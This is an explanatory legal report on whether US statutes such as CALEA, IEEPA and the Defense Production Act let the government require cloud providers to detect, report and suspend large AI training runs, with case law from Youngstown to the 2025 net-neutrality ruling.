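# US legal authority for imposing oversight capability duties on cloud compute providers

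## What a capability duty is and where the power to impose one comes from

Cloud compute providers, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, rent out computing power in their data centers over a network. Many developers of advanced AI train and run their models on these rented machines, and since 2021 the US government has made several attempts to conduct oversight through the providers. Most of those attempts concern information that providers must collect and pass on. It is harder to say whether federal law allows the government to impose a capability duty, which is a legal duty to build and maintain a technical means of oversight before anyone orders its use.

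Congress imposed a capability duty on telephone companies in 1994 through the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires carriers to be able to carry out lawful wiretaps. It has passed no equivalent law for computing power. Officials have instead used three broader statutes: the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which covers dealings with foreign interests during a declared emergency; the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which gives the President powers over industry for national defense; and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which is the basis for export licensing of commercial goods with military uses.

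### Why governments look to the cloud

The most relevant service here is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents processing, storage or networking and runs its own software on it. The provider owns and maintains the chips and bills the customer, but does not normally look at what the customer's software is doing.

Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, which are so expensive that many developers rent them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) base their case for oversight on this reliance on rented chips. Few customers need computing power on this scale, so a rule aimed at the largest jobs would leave nearly all others unaffected. Providers also give governments a second source of information about AI companies, which otherwise choose what to disclose and have growing reasons to disclose less. Airlines and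 banks already do similar work for the state when they check identities, keep records and turn some customers away.

When no one monitors remote use of advanced chips, it may be discovered only through outside reporting. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips remotely through Amazon's cloud. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says this came to light only because Reuters journalists combed through Chinese procurement documents.

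Heim and colleagues think billing records and basic hardware data would probably be enough for a provider to tell a large training run from other work and to estimate its size. The estimate multiplies the number of chips by the operations each chip performs per second and the seconds of use. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips and each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a plausible figure for an H100. Together they perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second and pass 10^26 operations after about 145 days. The provider knows the number of chips and the hours, but it has to measure or estimate the sustained rate, which depends partly on the customer's code. Providers currently can't determine finer details, such as what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. A customer can also disguise its workload,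 and Heim and colleagues list resistance to evasion among the unsolved problems.

A rule written only for rental businesses would also miss developers that train in their own data centers. Heim and colleagues would count such in-house computing as provision, so that a company could not avoid the duty by failing to name itself as a customer.

### Building, identifying, reporting and ordering

The law treats separately four things that discussions of "compute oversight" often combine. Three are duties on the company to build a means of oversight, identify its customers, and report facts to the government. The fourth is the power of an official or a judge to order the company to use the means of oversight it has built. Most of the cloud examples below come from the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), a customer-identification ("know your customer," or KYC) proposal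 that never took effect.

| Duty or power | Telephone example | Cloud example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability duty | Under CALEA, a carrier must be able to isolate a subscriber's calls and deliver them to the government. | Under California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, operators of large computing clusters would have needed the ability to shut down promptly the machines a customer was using to train or run models. |
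| Customer-identification duty | Under robocall rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), phone companies must know their customers and act to keep illegal calls off their networks. | Under the 2024 proposal, providers would have collected and checked a foreign customer's name, address and means of payment before opening an account. |
| Reporting duty | Carriers must notify the FCC of major network outages. | Under the same proposal, a provider would have had 15 days to report a foreign customer's training run once it knew that the model could aid malicious cyber activity. |
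| Power to order use | Under the Wiretap Act of 1968, a judge can order a carrier to help intercept a suspect's calls. | Under the same proposal, the Secretary of Commerce could have ordered providers to refuse or restrict accounts for foreign persons involved in malicious cyber activity. |

The legal authority to order a wiretap and the technical capability to carry it out can exist separately. Judges could order wiretaps for about 25 years before CALEA, and carriers gave whatever help their equipment allowed. Even a carrier with perfect wiretap equipment may not listen to anyone without a court order.

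The distinction between a duty to report and a duty to build capability is the easiest to miss. Under the Commerce proposal, a provider had to report a covered training run once it had "knowledge" of it. Providers would also have had to describe the tools they used to detect such runs in a yearly certification. This implied that they needed some detection procedure, and Commerce could have recommended changes if it was dissatisfied with the description. But the proposal did not separately require detection equipment that met a particular standard, so a provider could honestly report everything it knew while knowing very little.

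Heim and colleagues sort duties differently, by the provider's role: securing systems, keeping records, verifying, and enforcing. They treat reporting separately. These categories work well for policy design but don't match the legal distinctions. Their "verification" covers both checking a customer's identity, which is mostly paperwork, and checking the properties of a workload, which may take new engineering. A statute could easily authorize identity checks without authorizing workload checks.

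Capability duties also raise their own objections. Every covered company must pay to build the capability in advance, even if it never receives an order, and the capability may weaken its customers' privacy. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) finds significant constitutional concerns where oversight requires access to encrypted user data or forces a provider to build a means of decryption.

### Why an executive order is not enough

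An executive order is a written directive from the President, usually to federal officials. It has legal force only if it rests on the President's constitutional powers or on a power Congress has delegated (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). The leading case on this limit is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

In April 1952, during the Korean War and a few hours before a national steel strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies obeyed under protest and sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in June. Justice Black wrote for the majority that presidential power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself." No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had rejected an amendment in 1947 that would have allowed such seizures in emergencies.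 The majority also held that the president's power as commander in chief did not allow him to take private property to keep production going, because that was a job for lawmakers. The Defense Production Act (DPA), then two years old, contained a procedure for taking property, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions and called the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming."

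Courts now mostly use the test in Justice Jackson's concurring opinion. The President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, expressly or implicitly, and anyone challenging it then carries a heavy burden. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the outcome is uncertain and depends a good deal on events. A President who acts against the will of Congress can rely only on his own constitutional powers, minus any powers Congress has over the subject. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last and weakest category because Congress had already provided other ways to take over industrial property.

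An order directly requiring Amazon to log its customers' training runs, without citing a statute, would need a constitutional power over private data centers inside the United States. The steel case makes such a power hard to find, since Truman lost even with a war in progress. If a statute supports the order, the question becomes what the statute covers. Jackson thought courts should not read granted powers too narrowly, and he noted that Congress may delegate more loosely in foreign affairs than in domestic ones. Both remarks help a government that wants to use an old statute on a new technology, though the second helps more with foreign customers than with American ones.

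In practice, a President who wants to bind cloud providers directs an agency to use a statute, and the agency writes a rule. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, worked this way. Companies can challenge the rule in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the Supreme Court has held that the act does not allow direct review of the President's own actions. A later President can also revoke the order, as President Trump did with Executive Order 14110 in January 2025.

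The agency needs a statute just as much as the President does. Agencies get their authority to regulate from laws that Congress enacts, and they must identify that authority whenever they propose or issue a rule, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013). The FCC has already lost a case over something close to a capability duty. In 2003 it required equipment able to receive digital television to recognize a "broadcast flag", a code in the signal that stops the device from redistributing the program. In *Amer Library Assn, et al v. FCC, et al* (2005), the D.C. Circuit held the rule invalid because the FCC had relied on its general jurisdiction over communications and cited no specific provision giving it authority over receivers once a transmission was complete. The parallel is imperfect because the rule was meant to protect copyright rather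 than enable government oversight, but it did require companies to build a control into their products.

Rules also differ in how firmly they bind:

- **Proposed rule.** The agency publishes a draft and invites comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. It binds nobody. The 2024 customer-identification rule got no further.
- **Interim final rule.** The agency makes the rule binding at once and takes comments afterwards. It usually has to show good cause for skipping the draft. The November 2026 export rule on remote access to chips is of this kind.
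- **Final rule.** The agency considers the comments, answers the main criticisms and publishes a binding text, which generally takes effect at least 30 days later.

Removing a binding rule normally takes another rule. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency responsible for the compute rules under all three statutes, announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips from the last days of the Biden administration. BIS had never enforced the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations until BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed it eighteen months later.

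### A test case and five questions

Each statute is easier to judge against the same concrete demand. Suppose the government issued a rule under which every large US cloud provider must:

- (a) identify its customers;
- (b) be able to detect and log training runs above 10^26 operations;
- (c) report those runs to the government; and
- (d) be able to suspend them on lawful order.

The rule applies to American and foreign customers alike. Nobody has proposed this exact rule, though Heim and colleagues favor extending record keeping to domestic customers and adding verification and enforcement. Executive Order 14110 used the same 10^26 figure for its own reporting requirement.

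Part (a) is a customer-identification duty and part (c) a reporting duty. Parts (b) and (d) are capability duties, which a statute is most likely to fall short of authorizing. Part (d) also depends on law outside the rule, because there can be a "lawful order" only if some judge or official has the power to halt a training run. A statute that supported requiring the shutdown capability might not specify who may order its use, or on what evidence. Applying the rule to American customers is just as demanding. The 2024 proposal exempted accounts whose customer and owners were all US persons, so even if it had become final, it would not have covered a purely American training run.

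Five questions then bring out the differences between statutes:

1. **Who can be bound?** A power over people who export chips does not obviously extend to a company in Virginia that keeps its chips and rents out time on them.
2. **What act can be required?** Forbidding a transaction, demanding information and ordering a company to install equipment are different things, and a power to do one may not include the others.
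3. **What triggers the power?** It may depend on a declared emergency, a foreign party, a defense need or a shipment abroad. CALEA needs no trigger of this sort; its duty is always on.
4. **Who enforces it, and with what penalty?** The largest training runs cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, so a small fixed fine would be one more business expense.
5. **When does it end?** Detection systems take time and money to build. A provider that expects the duty to disappear with the next President has every reason to do the minimum.

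### Main steps, 1994 to November 2026

- **October 25, 1994:** President Clinton signs CALEA.
- **August 2005:** The FCC votes to extend CALEA to broadband providers and some internet telephone services.
- **April 1, 2015:** President Obama declares an emergency over malicious cyber activity under IEEPA (Executive Order 13694).
- **August 13, 2018:** President Trump signs ECRA as part of the annual defense act.
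- **January 19, 2021:** President Trump orders Commerce to write customer-identification rules for IaaS providers (Executive Order 13984).
- **October 30, 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which adds the reporting of large training runs.
- **January 29, 2024:** Commerce publishes the proposed customer-identification rule for cloud providers.
- **September 11, 2024:** BIS proposes a reporting rule for AI developers and owners of large computing clusters under the DPA.
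- **January 15, 2025:** BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **January 20, 2025:** President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **February 20, 2026:** The Supreme Court holds that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, a decision summarized in the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).
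- **November 19, 2026:** The BIS interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips takes effect.

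## CALEA: a capability duty written into statute

By the early 1990s, judges were approving wiretaps that carriers could not fully carry out. The FBI told Congress of 183 instances in which technical obstacles had kept agencies from completing authorized surveillance, according to Judge David Tatel's opinion in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (D.C. Cir. 2000). Cellular networks could support only a limited number of wiretaps at once, and features such as call forwarding and speed dialing made calls harder to follow. Congress responded by imposing a capability duty on carriers. Carriers, privacy groups and the government have argued over its wording ever since, and their disputes help show how much explicit text settles and how broadly an agency can interpret it.

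### What a carrier must be able to do

The duty is in section 103 of CALEA, which appears with the rest of the act in the U.S. Code's *Title 47* (2011). A carrier must ensure that its equipment, facilities or services can do four things:

1. The carrier must be able to pick out the communications of one subscriber and let the government intercept them, normally as they happen, without giving it anyone else's.
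2. It must be able to provide "call-identifying information", which concerns where a communication comes from and where it goes. The duty extends only to information that is reasonably available to the carrier, and the government must be able to match it to the right call.
3. It must be able to deliver all this in a form that agents can send on to another location, so that they need not work from the carrier's building.
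4. It must be able to do so unobtrusively, while protecting both other people's communications and the secrecy of the surveillance.

The act specifies the capabilities carriers must have and leaves the engineering to them. It does not authorize law enforcement agencies to require a particular design or to stop a carrier from introducing a new service.

Under Section 105, an interception inside a carrier's switching premises, where the carrier connects calls, may begin only with lawful authorization and the active involvement of one of the carrier's employees. Police therefore can't activate such a wiretap from their own offices, even with a valid order.

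The act treats capacity separately, because a carrier that could run only one wiretap at a time might satisfy section 103 and still be of little use in a large city. The Attorney General publishes estimates of how many simultaneous wiretaps agencies will need, and carriers get several years to prepare for that number.

### Who makes the rules and who enforces them

Congress stated the duty itself and divided the remaining work among the FCC, the Attorney General and the courts.

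Under 47 U.S.C. 229, a companion provision that Congress passed with CALEA, the FCC may issue the rules "necessary to implement" the act and must issue rules on the safeguard in section 105. It also settles disputes about technical standards and decides, within a year of receiving a petition, whether compliance is "reasonably achievable" for particular newer equipment. It can punish carriers for breaking its CALEA rules in the same way as for breaking its other rules. In 2006 it copied the requirements of section 103 into its own regulations so that it could enforce them, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025).

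The Attorney General can sue a carrier in federal court for violating the statute. Before ordering compliance, the judge must find that law enforcement has no reasonable alternative, such as another carrier's facilities. The judge must also find that the carrier could reasonably comply with available technology, or could have if it had acted in time. The judge sets a reasonable deadline and may impose a civil fine of up to $10,000 a day.

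Congress eased the burden on carriers by letting industry bodies write the technical standards. It also excused equipment from before 1995 until it was replaced or underwent a major upgrade, unless the government paid to modify it. Carriers had to decrypt only messages that they had encrypted themselves and held the keys to.

Even so, compliance was slow. Congress gave carriers four years, until October 1998, and let the FCC grant extensions of up to two years where the technology was not ready. The general deadline became June 30, 2000, almost six years after President Clinton signed the act. A statute imposing capability duties on cloud compute providers would probably need a similar period, because methods for recognizing training runs are less mature than wiretapping was in 1994.

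### The first court test: the FBI's "punch list"

The first major dispute concerned how much information the four capabilities covered. The Telecommunications Industry Association published a technical standard in 1997. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the standard went too far and asked the FCC to remove two capabilities from it. The Justice Department and the FBI asked for nine more, which became known as the "punch list". In 1999 the FCC kept both disputed capabilities and added four of the nine in full and two in part. Industry and privacy groups then challenged six capabilities in the D.C. Circuit.

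| Capability | What the government would receive | Ruling in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Dialed digits | Every digit the subscriber presses after a call connects | Against the FCC |
| Conference-call changes | Signals showing who joins a call, leaves it or goes on hold | Against the FCC |
| Subscriber signals | Signals from features such as call forwarding and call waiting | Against the FCC |
| Network signals | Busy signals, special dial tones and message-waiting indicators | Against the FCC |
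| Antenna location | The tower a mobile phone used at the start and end of a call | For the FCC |
| Packet data | The address and content of data sent in packets | For the FCC |

The FCC lost on the first four because it had not explained its reasoning. Under the act, dialed numbers and signals count as call-identifying information only if they show a communication's "origin, direction, destination, or termination". The FCC had used "origin" for a call-waiting tone and described putting someone on hold as a "temporary origin", without explaining how the term could cover either. The industry standard defined the same terms by telephone numbers. Congress had allowed the FCC to change that standard only where it was deficient, and the FCC had not identified any deficiency in those definitions.

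The FCC also handled cost poorly. Using figures from five software suppliers, it estimated revenue of $916 million from the original standard and another $414 million from the punch list. It called the additional expense "not so exorbitant" as to rule out the new capabilities. When the judges asked whether an increase of 90 percent, instead of 45, would have been too much, the FCC's lawyer could only suppose that it was a matter of drawing lines. The FCC also had not compared the punch list with cheaper ways of getting the same information.

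Dialed digits also raised a privacy problem, because people key in bank account numbers, voicemail passwords and prescription numbers after a call connects. Those digits are the content of a communication, and collecting content normally requires a full wiretap warrant based on probable cause. The FCC wanted carriers to be able to provide all the digits under a pen register order, a much weaker order for collecting the numbers a person dials. It acknowledged the risk but did not explain how its rule would protect privacy.

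The court upheld the antenna location requirement because the FCC could tie it to specific words in the statute. Under CALEA, an agency with only a pen register order may not receive information that discloses a subscriber's physical location, apart from what the telephone number reveals. That limit would serve no purpose unless call-identifying information could include location. The court also saw that the FCC had considered privacy, since it had rejected a request from the New York police for continuous, precise tracking.

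The argument over packet data was mostly about whether carriers could separate a packet's header, which contains its address, from its body, which contains part of the message. Carriers claimed they couldn't give the government one without the other. The D.C. Circuit accepted the requirement, partly because the FCC had taken the privacy problem seriously and asked the industry to study it further. The court also pointed out that the act never requires a carrier to hand over anything the government has no authority to receive.

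The challengers' victory lasted only until April 2002, when the FCC concluded in its order *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* that the act authorized all four of the rejected capabilities. It gave carriers until June 30 to provide them. The FCC could return to the same statutory text and explain its reasoning more fully, which it could not do for the broadcast flag because it had no statutory text to rely on.

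### Extending the duty to the internet

The second major case was about who must comply. In 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to apply CALEA to broadband internet access and to voice over internet protocol (VoIP), which carries telephone calls over broadband. The FCC agreed in 2005. The American Council on Education, which represents colleges and universities, and other groups challenged the decision.

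CALEA exempts companies "insofar as they are engaged in providing information services", a term that covers storing, processing and retrieving information via telecommunications. This created a difficulty because the FCC had already decided under a different law, the Communications Act, that cable broadband was an information service, and the Supreme Court had upheld that view in 2005.

To get around this, the FCC relied on a clause in CALEA's definition of a carrier that lawyers call the substantial-replacement provision. It lets the FCC treat a company as a carrier if three conditions hold:

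- The company provides a service that switches or transmits communications.
- The service replaces a substantial portion of local telephone service.
- Treating the company as a carrier is in the public interest.

The FCC found that broadband and VoIP met all three conditions. Both carried communications between people. Broadband had replaced the telephone line that customers once used for dial-up internet access, and VoIP had replaced the ordinary phone call. The FCC also found that coverage served the public interest, because law enforcement needed it and applying the act evenly would not harm competition or innovation. It therefore applied CALEA to the part of broadband service that transmitted data, but not to functions such as e-mail storage and web hosting.

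In *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006), the D.C. Circuit upheld this by two votes to one. Judge David Sentelle wrote for the majority that the FCC could classify broadband differently under the two laws because their wording and purposes differed. CALEA exists to help law enforcement, and its substantial-replacement provision expressly leaves the FCC to decide which new services to include. The phrase "insofar as" also suggested that a company could be only partly covered by the act. The court asked only whether the FCC's interpretation was reasonable, and Sentelle wrote that it could not replace a reasonable interpretation with an even better one.

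Judge Harry Edwards thought the majority had let the FCC erase the exclusion. Every information service reaches its customers "via telecommunications", since that is part of the definition. He argued that if the FCC could separate out the telecommunications part and regulate it, the exclusion would protect nothing. He called the FCC's account of mixed services "utter gobbledygook" and wrote that the agency "must lobby for a new statute" if it wanted power over broadband. He did not raise this objection to covering VoIP, which does the same job as a telephone and which the FCC had never classed as an information service.

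Edwards had a strong textual argument. The phrase "insofar as" shows that Congress expected some companies to offer both kinds of service, but a company that offers two services is different from a single service with two parts. The majority's best support was the replacement provision's express grant of power, which would still give the FCC some support now that courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Without that provision, the FCC would have had little basis for extending a telephone law to broadband.

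### Salt Typhoon and the limits of section 105

In September 2024, news reports revealed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese government, had broken into American communications companies. The FCC counts at least eight victims, and SecurityWeek reported at least nine. The hackers gained access to wiretap and data requests that the government had made under CALEA, according to *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. Foreign spies could therefore learn from the records of lawful surveillance. A compute oversight system would create similar targets. A rival government would value a log of every large training run, and a saboteur could do a lot of damage with a mechanism for suspending those runs.

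On January 15, 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC adopted a declaratory ruling that section 105 requires carriers to secure their networks. *FCC May Be Overstepping on Cybersecurity*, from the think tank American Action Forum, pointed out that a declaratory ruling interprets existing law and is not a binding rule. The FCC still treated the obligation as effective immediately.

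The FCC began with section 105, which allows interceptions within a carrier's switching premises only with lawful authorization. It inferred that carriers must prevent all unauthorized interceptions, including those by foreign hackers. To do that, carriers would probably need basic protections such as strong passwords, multifactor authentication and prompt repair of known flaws. They would need them across the whole company, because a hacker can move from an office computer to a telephone switch. The practical advice was sensible, but with each step the FCC's reasoning moved further from the text of section 105, which is about how a wiretap begins. The FCC also proposed broader security rules that relied partly on the same interpretation.

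Three industry associations asked the FCC to reconsider. On November 20, 2025, under a new chairman, it withdrew both the ruling and the proposed rules by two votes to one. The majority gave three main legal reasons:

- Section 105 covers interceptions "within its switching premises", while the January ruling covered every part of a carrier's business.
- Most courts understand "interception" as acquiring a communication while it is in transit, but the security measures would also have protected stored data.
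- The FCC can enforce its own CALEA rules, but Congress appears to have left enforcement of the bare statute to the courts, so the FCC should have proposed a rule and taken comments.

The majority also thought that the January ruling was too vague to improve security and that voluntary cooperation was working better. Carriers had told the FCC that they were repairing flaws faster, tightening access controls and sharing more information about threats. Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented. She supported cooperation but wrote that "handshake agreements without teeth" would not stop government-backed hackers and that the FCC had withdrawn its only meaningful response to the attack.

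The text of section 105 did not change during this period. Carriers must still ensure that nobody activates an interception in their switching premises without lawful authorization and an employee's involvement. Even under the narrower November interpretation, that arguably requires some protection against hackers who try to use the wiretap equipment itself. The broader duty to secure the whole network lasted about ten months. It depended on the FCC's interpretation, so two commissioners could end it without Congress. A formal rule would have been harder to remove, but it would still have faced the objection that section 105 is about switching premises. The November decision is also an interpretation, so a later FCC could reject it.

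### Could the FCC reach rented AI chips?

The FCC brought broadband under CALEA in 2005, but the statute makes it very difficult to add cloud computing in the same way.

A company is ordinarily a carrier under CALEA if it transmits or switches communications "as a common carrier for hire", which roughly means that it offers to carry communications for the general public. A company renting out AI chips sells computation instead. Large cloud companies also sell network connections, and some of those services might come under CALEA if they serve the public. Even then, the duty would apply only to the connection, not to the chips.

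The information-services exclusion is a further obstacle. It covers "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing, retrieving, utilizing, or making available information via telecommunications". This 1994 definition closely fits cloud computing. A customer training a model on rented chips stores a dataset, processes it and retrieves the finished model over a network. The FCC's 2005 decision also left web hosting, an early and simple form of cloud computing, outside CALEA.

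A government lawyer could cite Edwards's dissent to argue that computing falls outside the exclusion. Edwards warned that once the FCC separated e-mail storage from the transmission of messages, the storage was no longer a service offered "via telecommunications" and might lose the exclusion's protection. Even then, the government would have to show that a company renting out chips met either the ordinary definition of a carrier or all three parts of the substantial-replacement provision.

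| Condition | Broadband, as the FCC saw it in 2005 | Rented AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Switches or transmits communications | Yes. It carries the customer's traffic to and from the internet. | Mostly no. Chips exchange data with one another, but as part of a calculation. |
| Replaces a substantial portion of local telephone service | Yes. It replaced the dial-up connection. | No. Nobody gives up a telephone line in order to train a model. |
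| Coverage is in the public interest | Yes. Law enforcement needed access. | Possibly. The FCC could point to national security. |

Cloud compute providers most clearly fail the second condition, that the service replace local telephone service. The chips used for training don't replace any part of the local telephone network. An internet telephone company might run a replacement service on rented servers, but CALEA already covers that company. A strong public-interest case would not help, because all three conditions must be met.

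Even if a cloud provider were treated as a carrier under CALEA, it would have to be able to isolate a customer's communications and deliver them to the government, not count the operations in a training run or stop one. The FCC could not add those duties through its general rulemaking power under 47 U.S.C. 229, because its rules must implement the requirements already in CALEA.

A recent case under the Communications Act suggests that courts would be skeptical. In 2024 the FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service so that it could impose net neutrality, which requires internet providers to treat all traffic equally. On January 2, 2025, the Sixth Circuit struck down the rules, holding that broadband is an information service under the Act, as the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains. The judges determined the best reading of the statute themselves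 and did not defer to the FCC's reading, according to Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations*. Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025) concludes that the FCC will generally have no direct role in regulating broadband unless Congress acts.

The decision does not overturn the 2006 ruling on CALEA, which has its own definition of a carrier and its own replacement provision. But the 2006 majority relied heavily on deference, and a court starting afresh might agree with Edwards about broadband. The FCC would have a much weaker case for cloud computing, since broadband at least carries communications from one place to another. If a court considers broadband only an information service, it is unlikely to treat a cloud compute provider as a carrier.

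### CALEA against the test case

CALEA cannot support any part of the test case, because it does not cover cloud compute providers when they rent out chips. Congress could still use the act as a model, so it matters how much of the test case would fit if providers were covered.

CALEA has no real equivalent to part (a), identifying customers. It assumes that the government already knows whom it wants to wiretap, and the FCC's know-your-customer rules for robocalls are separate from it. CALEA has only a weak equivalent to part (c), reporting training runs. Carriers had to give the Attorney General statements about systems that lacked enough wiretap capacity, but those statements covered the equipment, not how customers were using it.

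The capability duties in parts (b) and (d) look closer to CALEA, though part (d) is the better match. A wiretap capability stays idle until the government presents an order about a particular subscriber. Under part (b), a provider would have to monitor all its customers continuously for large training runs, without suspecting any of them, so CALEA offers less of a precedent for it than the shared term "capability" suggests. Under part (d), the provider would build in advance a means of suspending a run and use it only on a lawful order, and a provision like section 105 could require one of its employees to be involved. Congress would still have to say who may issue that order, as it did for wiretaps long before it passed CALEA.

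Judged by the five questions, CALEA is a much firmer basis for oversight than its limited reach might suggest. It binds telecommunications carriers whether their customers are American or foreign. It also requires equipment manufacturers to supply the features carriers need at a reasonable charge, and a compute statute might need a similar provision for chipmakers. CALEA expressly requires carriers to build a capability, and no event has to trigger that duty.

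CALEA's penalties would be weak against the largest AI developers. At $10,000 a day, the maximum fine for the 145-day training run in the earlier example would be $1.45 million, a small fraction of what such a run costs. A company that defied the court's order would also risk being held in contempt, which may deter it more than the fine.

The duty has no expiry date. The FCC may exempt classes of carriers by rule after consulting the Attorney General, and it can give individual carriers more time, but no President can revoke CALEA by executive order. A carrier buying a switch it expects to use for twenty years can reasonably assume the duty will last as long as the switch.

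## IEEPA and the customer-identification rule for cloud providers

CALEA does not cover cloud compute providers because Congress wrote it for a single industry. IEEPA, the emergency-powers statute, is not limited to any industry, and BIS relied on it for the 2024 customer-identification proposal. But IEEPA requires a foreign interest, and a provider can't tell which of its customers are foreign without asking all of them.

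### What IEEPA permits

The President may use IEEPA only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The President must first declare a national emergency over that threat, and a new threat requires a new declaration. The United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter also requires the President to consult Congress where possible, immediately explain to it why the powers are necessary, and report to it at least every six months, but the President does not need its approval.

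The main powers are in section 1702. The President may investigate, regulate, "direct and compel", nullify, prevent or prohibit nearly anything a person can do with property, including holding, using and transferring it. The President may also block dealings in property during an investigation. These property powers apply only to property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest".

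A foreign customer's cloud account probably qualifies as property in which a foreign person has an interest. The customer has a contract to use the machines and stores data on them, and US sanctions regulations have long treated contracts and services as property. The government can therefore forbid an American provider to serve that customer, or allow the service on conditions. An American startup renting American-owned chips in Virginia normally involves no foreign interest for the government to regulate.

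Section 1702 also contains a power over records, which may be more useful for oversight. The President may require "any person" to keep "a full record" of a covered transaction and to supply "complete information" about it before, during or after the event. The President may also require information "otherwise necessary to enforce" the main provisions. A company may therefore have to create records as well as hand over existing ones. For example, a provider that must keep a full record of a foreign customer's training run has to measure some aspect of that run. This is the closest IEEPA comes to an express capability duty, but the provision covers records and does not mention equipment.

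The President may not use IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import or export of "information or informational materials", such as films, photographs and news feeds. Congress added the second exception in 1988 and extended it in 1994 to every format and medium, according to the amendment notes in the United States Code's *Presidential authorities* record.

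IEEPA's penalties are far heavier than CALEA's. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. A provider that unlawfully rented out $100 million of computing time could owe $200 million. Willful violations carry a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

In 2014, Congress added section 1708, which specifically addresses cyberespionage. It lets the President freeze the property of foreigners who steal American companies' technology over the internet. It places no duties on the companies whose servers the thieves use.

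### From a hacking emergency to a cloud rule

President Obama declared the relevant emergency in April 2015, in Executive Order 13694, over malicious cyber activity by people located largely abroad, and used it to freeze hackers' assets. On January 19, 2021, President Trump extended it to cloud services through Executive Order 13984. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them, and moving to new ones before investigators could obtain the records. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not know who their customers were. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules for verifying foreign customers' identities and restricting hackers' accounts.

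In October 2023, President Biden added a reporting requirement for AI training through Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2(c) directed Commerce to require US cloud providers to report whenever a foreign person used their services to train a large AI model that could aid malicious cyber activity. A companion provision covered identity checks by foreign resellers.

A President may use IEEPA's powers only to deal with the declared threat, which in this case was hacking. BIS therefore had to define the models its rule covered by their usefulness in cyberattacks. A model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a pathogen would have been hard to cover under this emergency. A President worried about such models could declare a new emergency if the threat came substantially from abroad.

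### What the proposal would have required

BIS asked for early comments in September 2021 and received 21. It published its draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, in January 2024. Providers would have had about a year to comply after a final rule.

| Step | What a US provider would have had to do |
|---|---|
| Collect | Obtain a customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and identify anyone who controlled the customer or owned at least 25 percent of it. |
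| Verify | Check foreign customers and foreign owners well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who they were, and decide in advance when to refuse, restrict or close an account if the check failed. |
| Keep records | Hold the information for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. |
| Supervise resellers | Make foreign resellers run similar programs, and drop within 30 days any reseller that the provider knew had not corrected its failings. |
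| Certify | Describe the program to Commerce every year, including the tools for detecting large training runs and the number of unverified foreign accounts. |
| Report training | Tell Commerce within 15 days about a foreign customer's covered training run. |
| Restrict accounts | Refuse or limit accounts when the Secretary ordered a "special measure" against a foreign person or jurisdiction. |

According to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, the training report would have included the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of chip. Providers would also have described how the developer protected its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and any security breach affecting them in the previous four years. BIS could then have asked follow-up questions, which providers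 would have had another 15 days to answer.

BIS defined the "knowledge" that triggered a report to include awareness that a reportable transaction was highly probable, as well as deliberate avoidance of the facts. A provider could not safely have ignored a foreign customer that rented 20,000 chips for five months, but it could have missed a training run that the customer split among several accounts.

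The special measures would have been too slow to stop a training run. The Secretary would first have investigated, consulted other departments and published a finding that a foreign person or jurisdiction was using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. Under the draft text, providers would then have had at least 180 days before they had to act, although BIS gave the figure as 30 days in its explanation of the rule. The 145-day run in the earlier example would have finished about a month before the 180 days ended. Each measure would have expired after a year unless the Secretary extended it.

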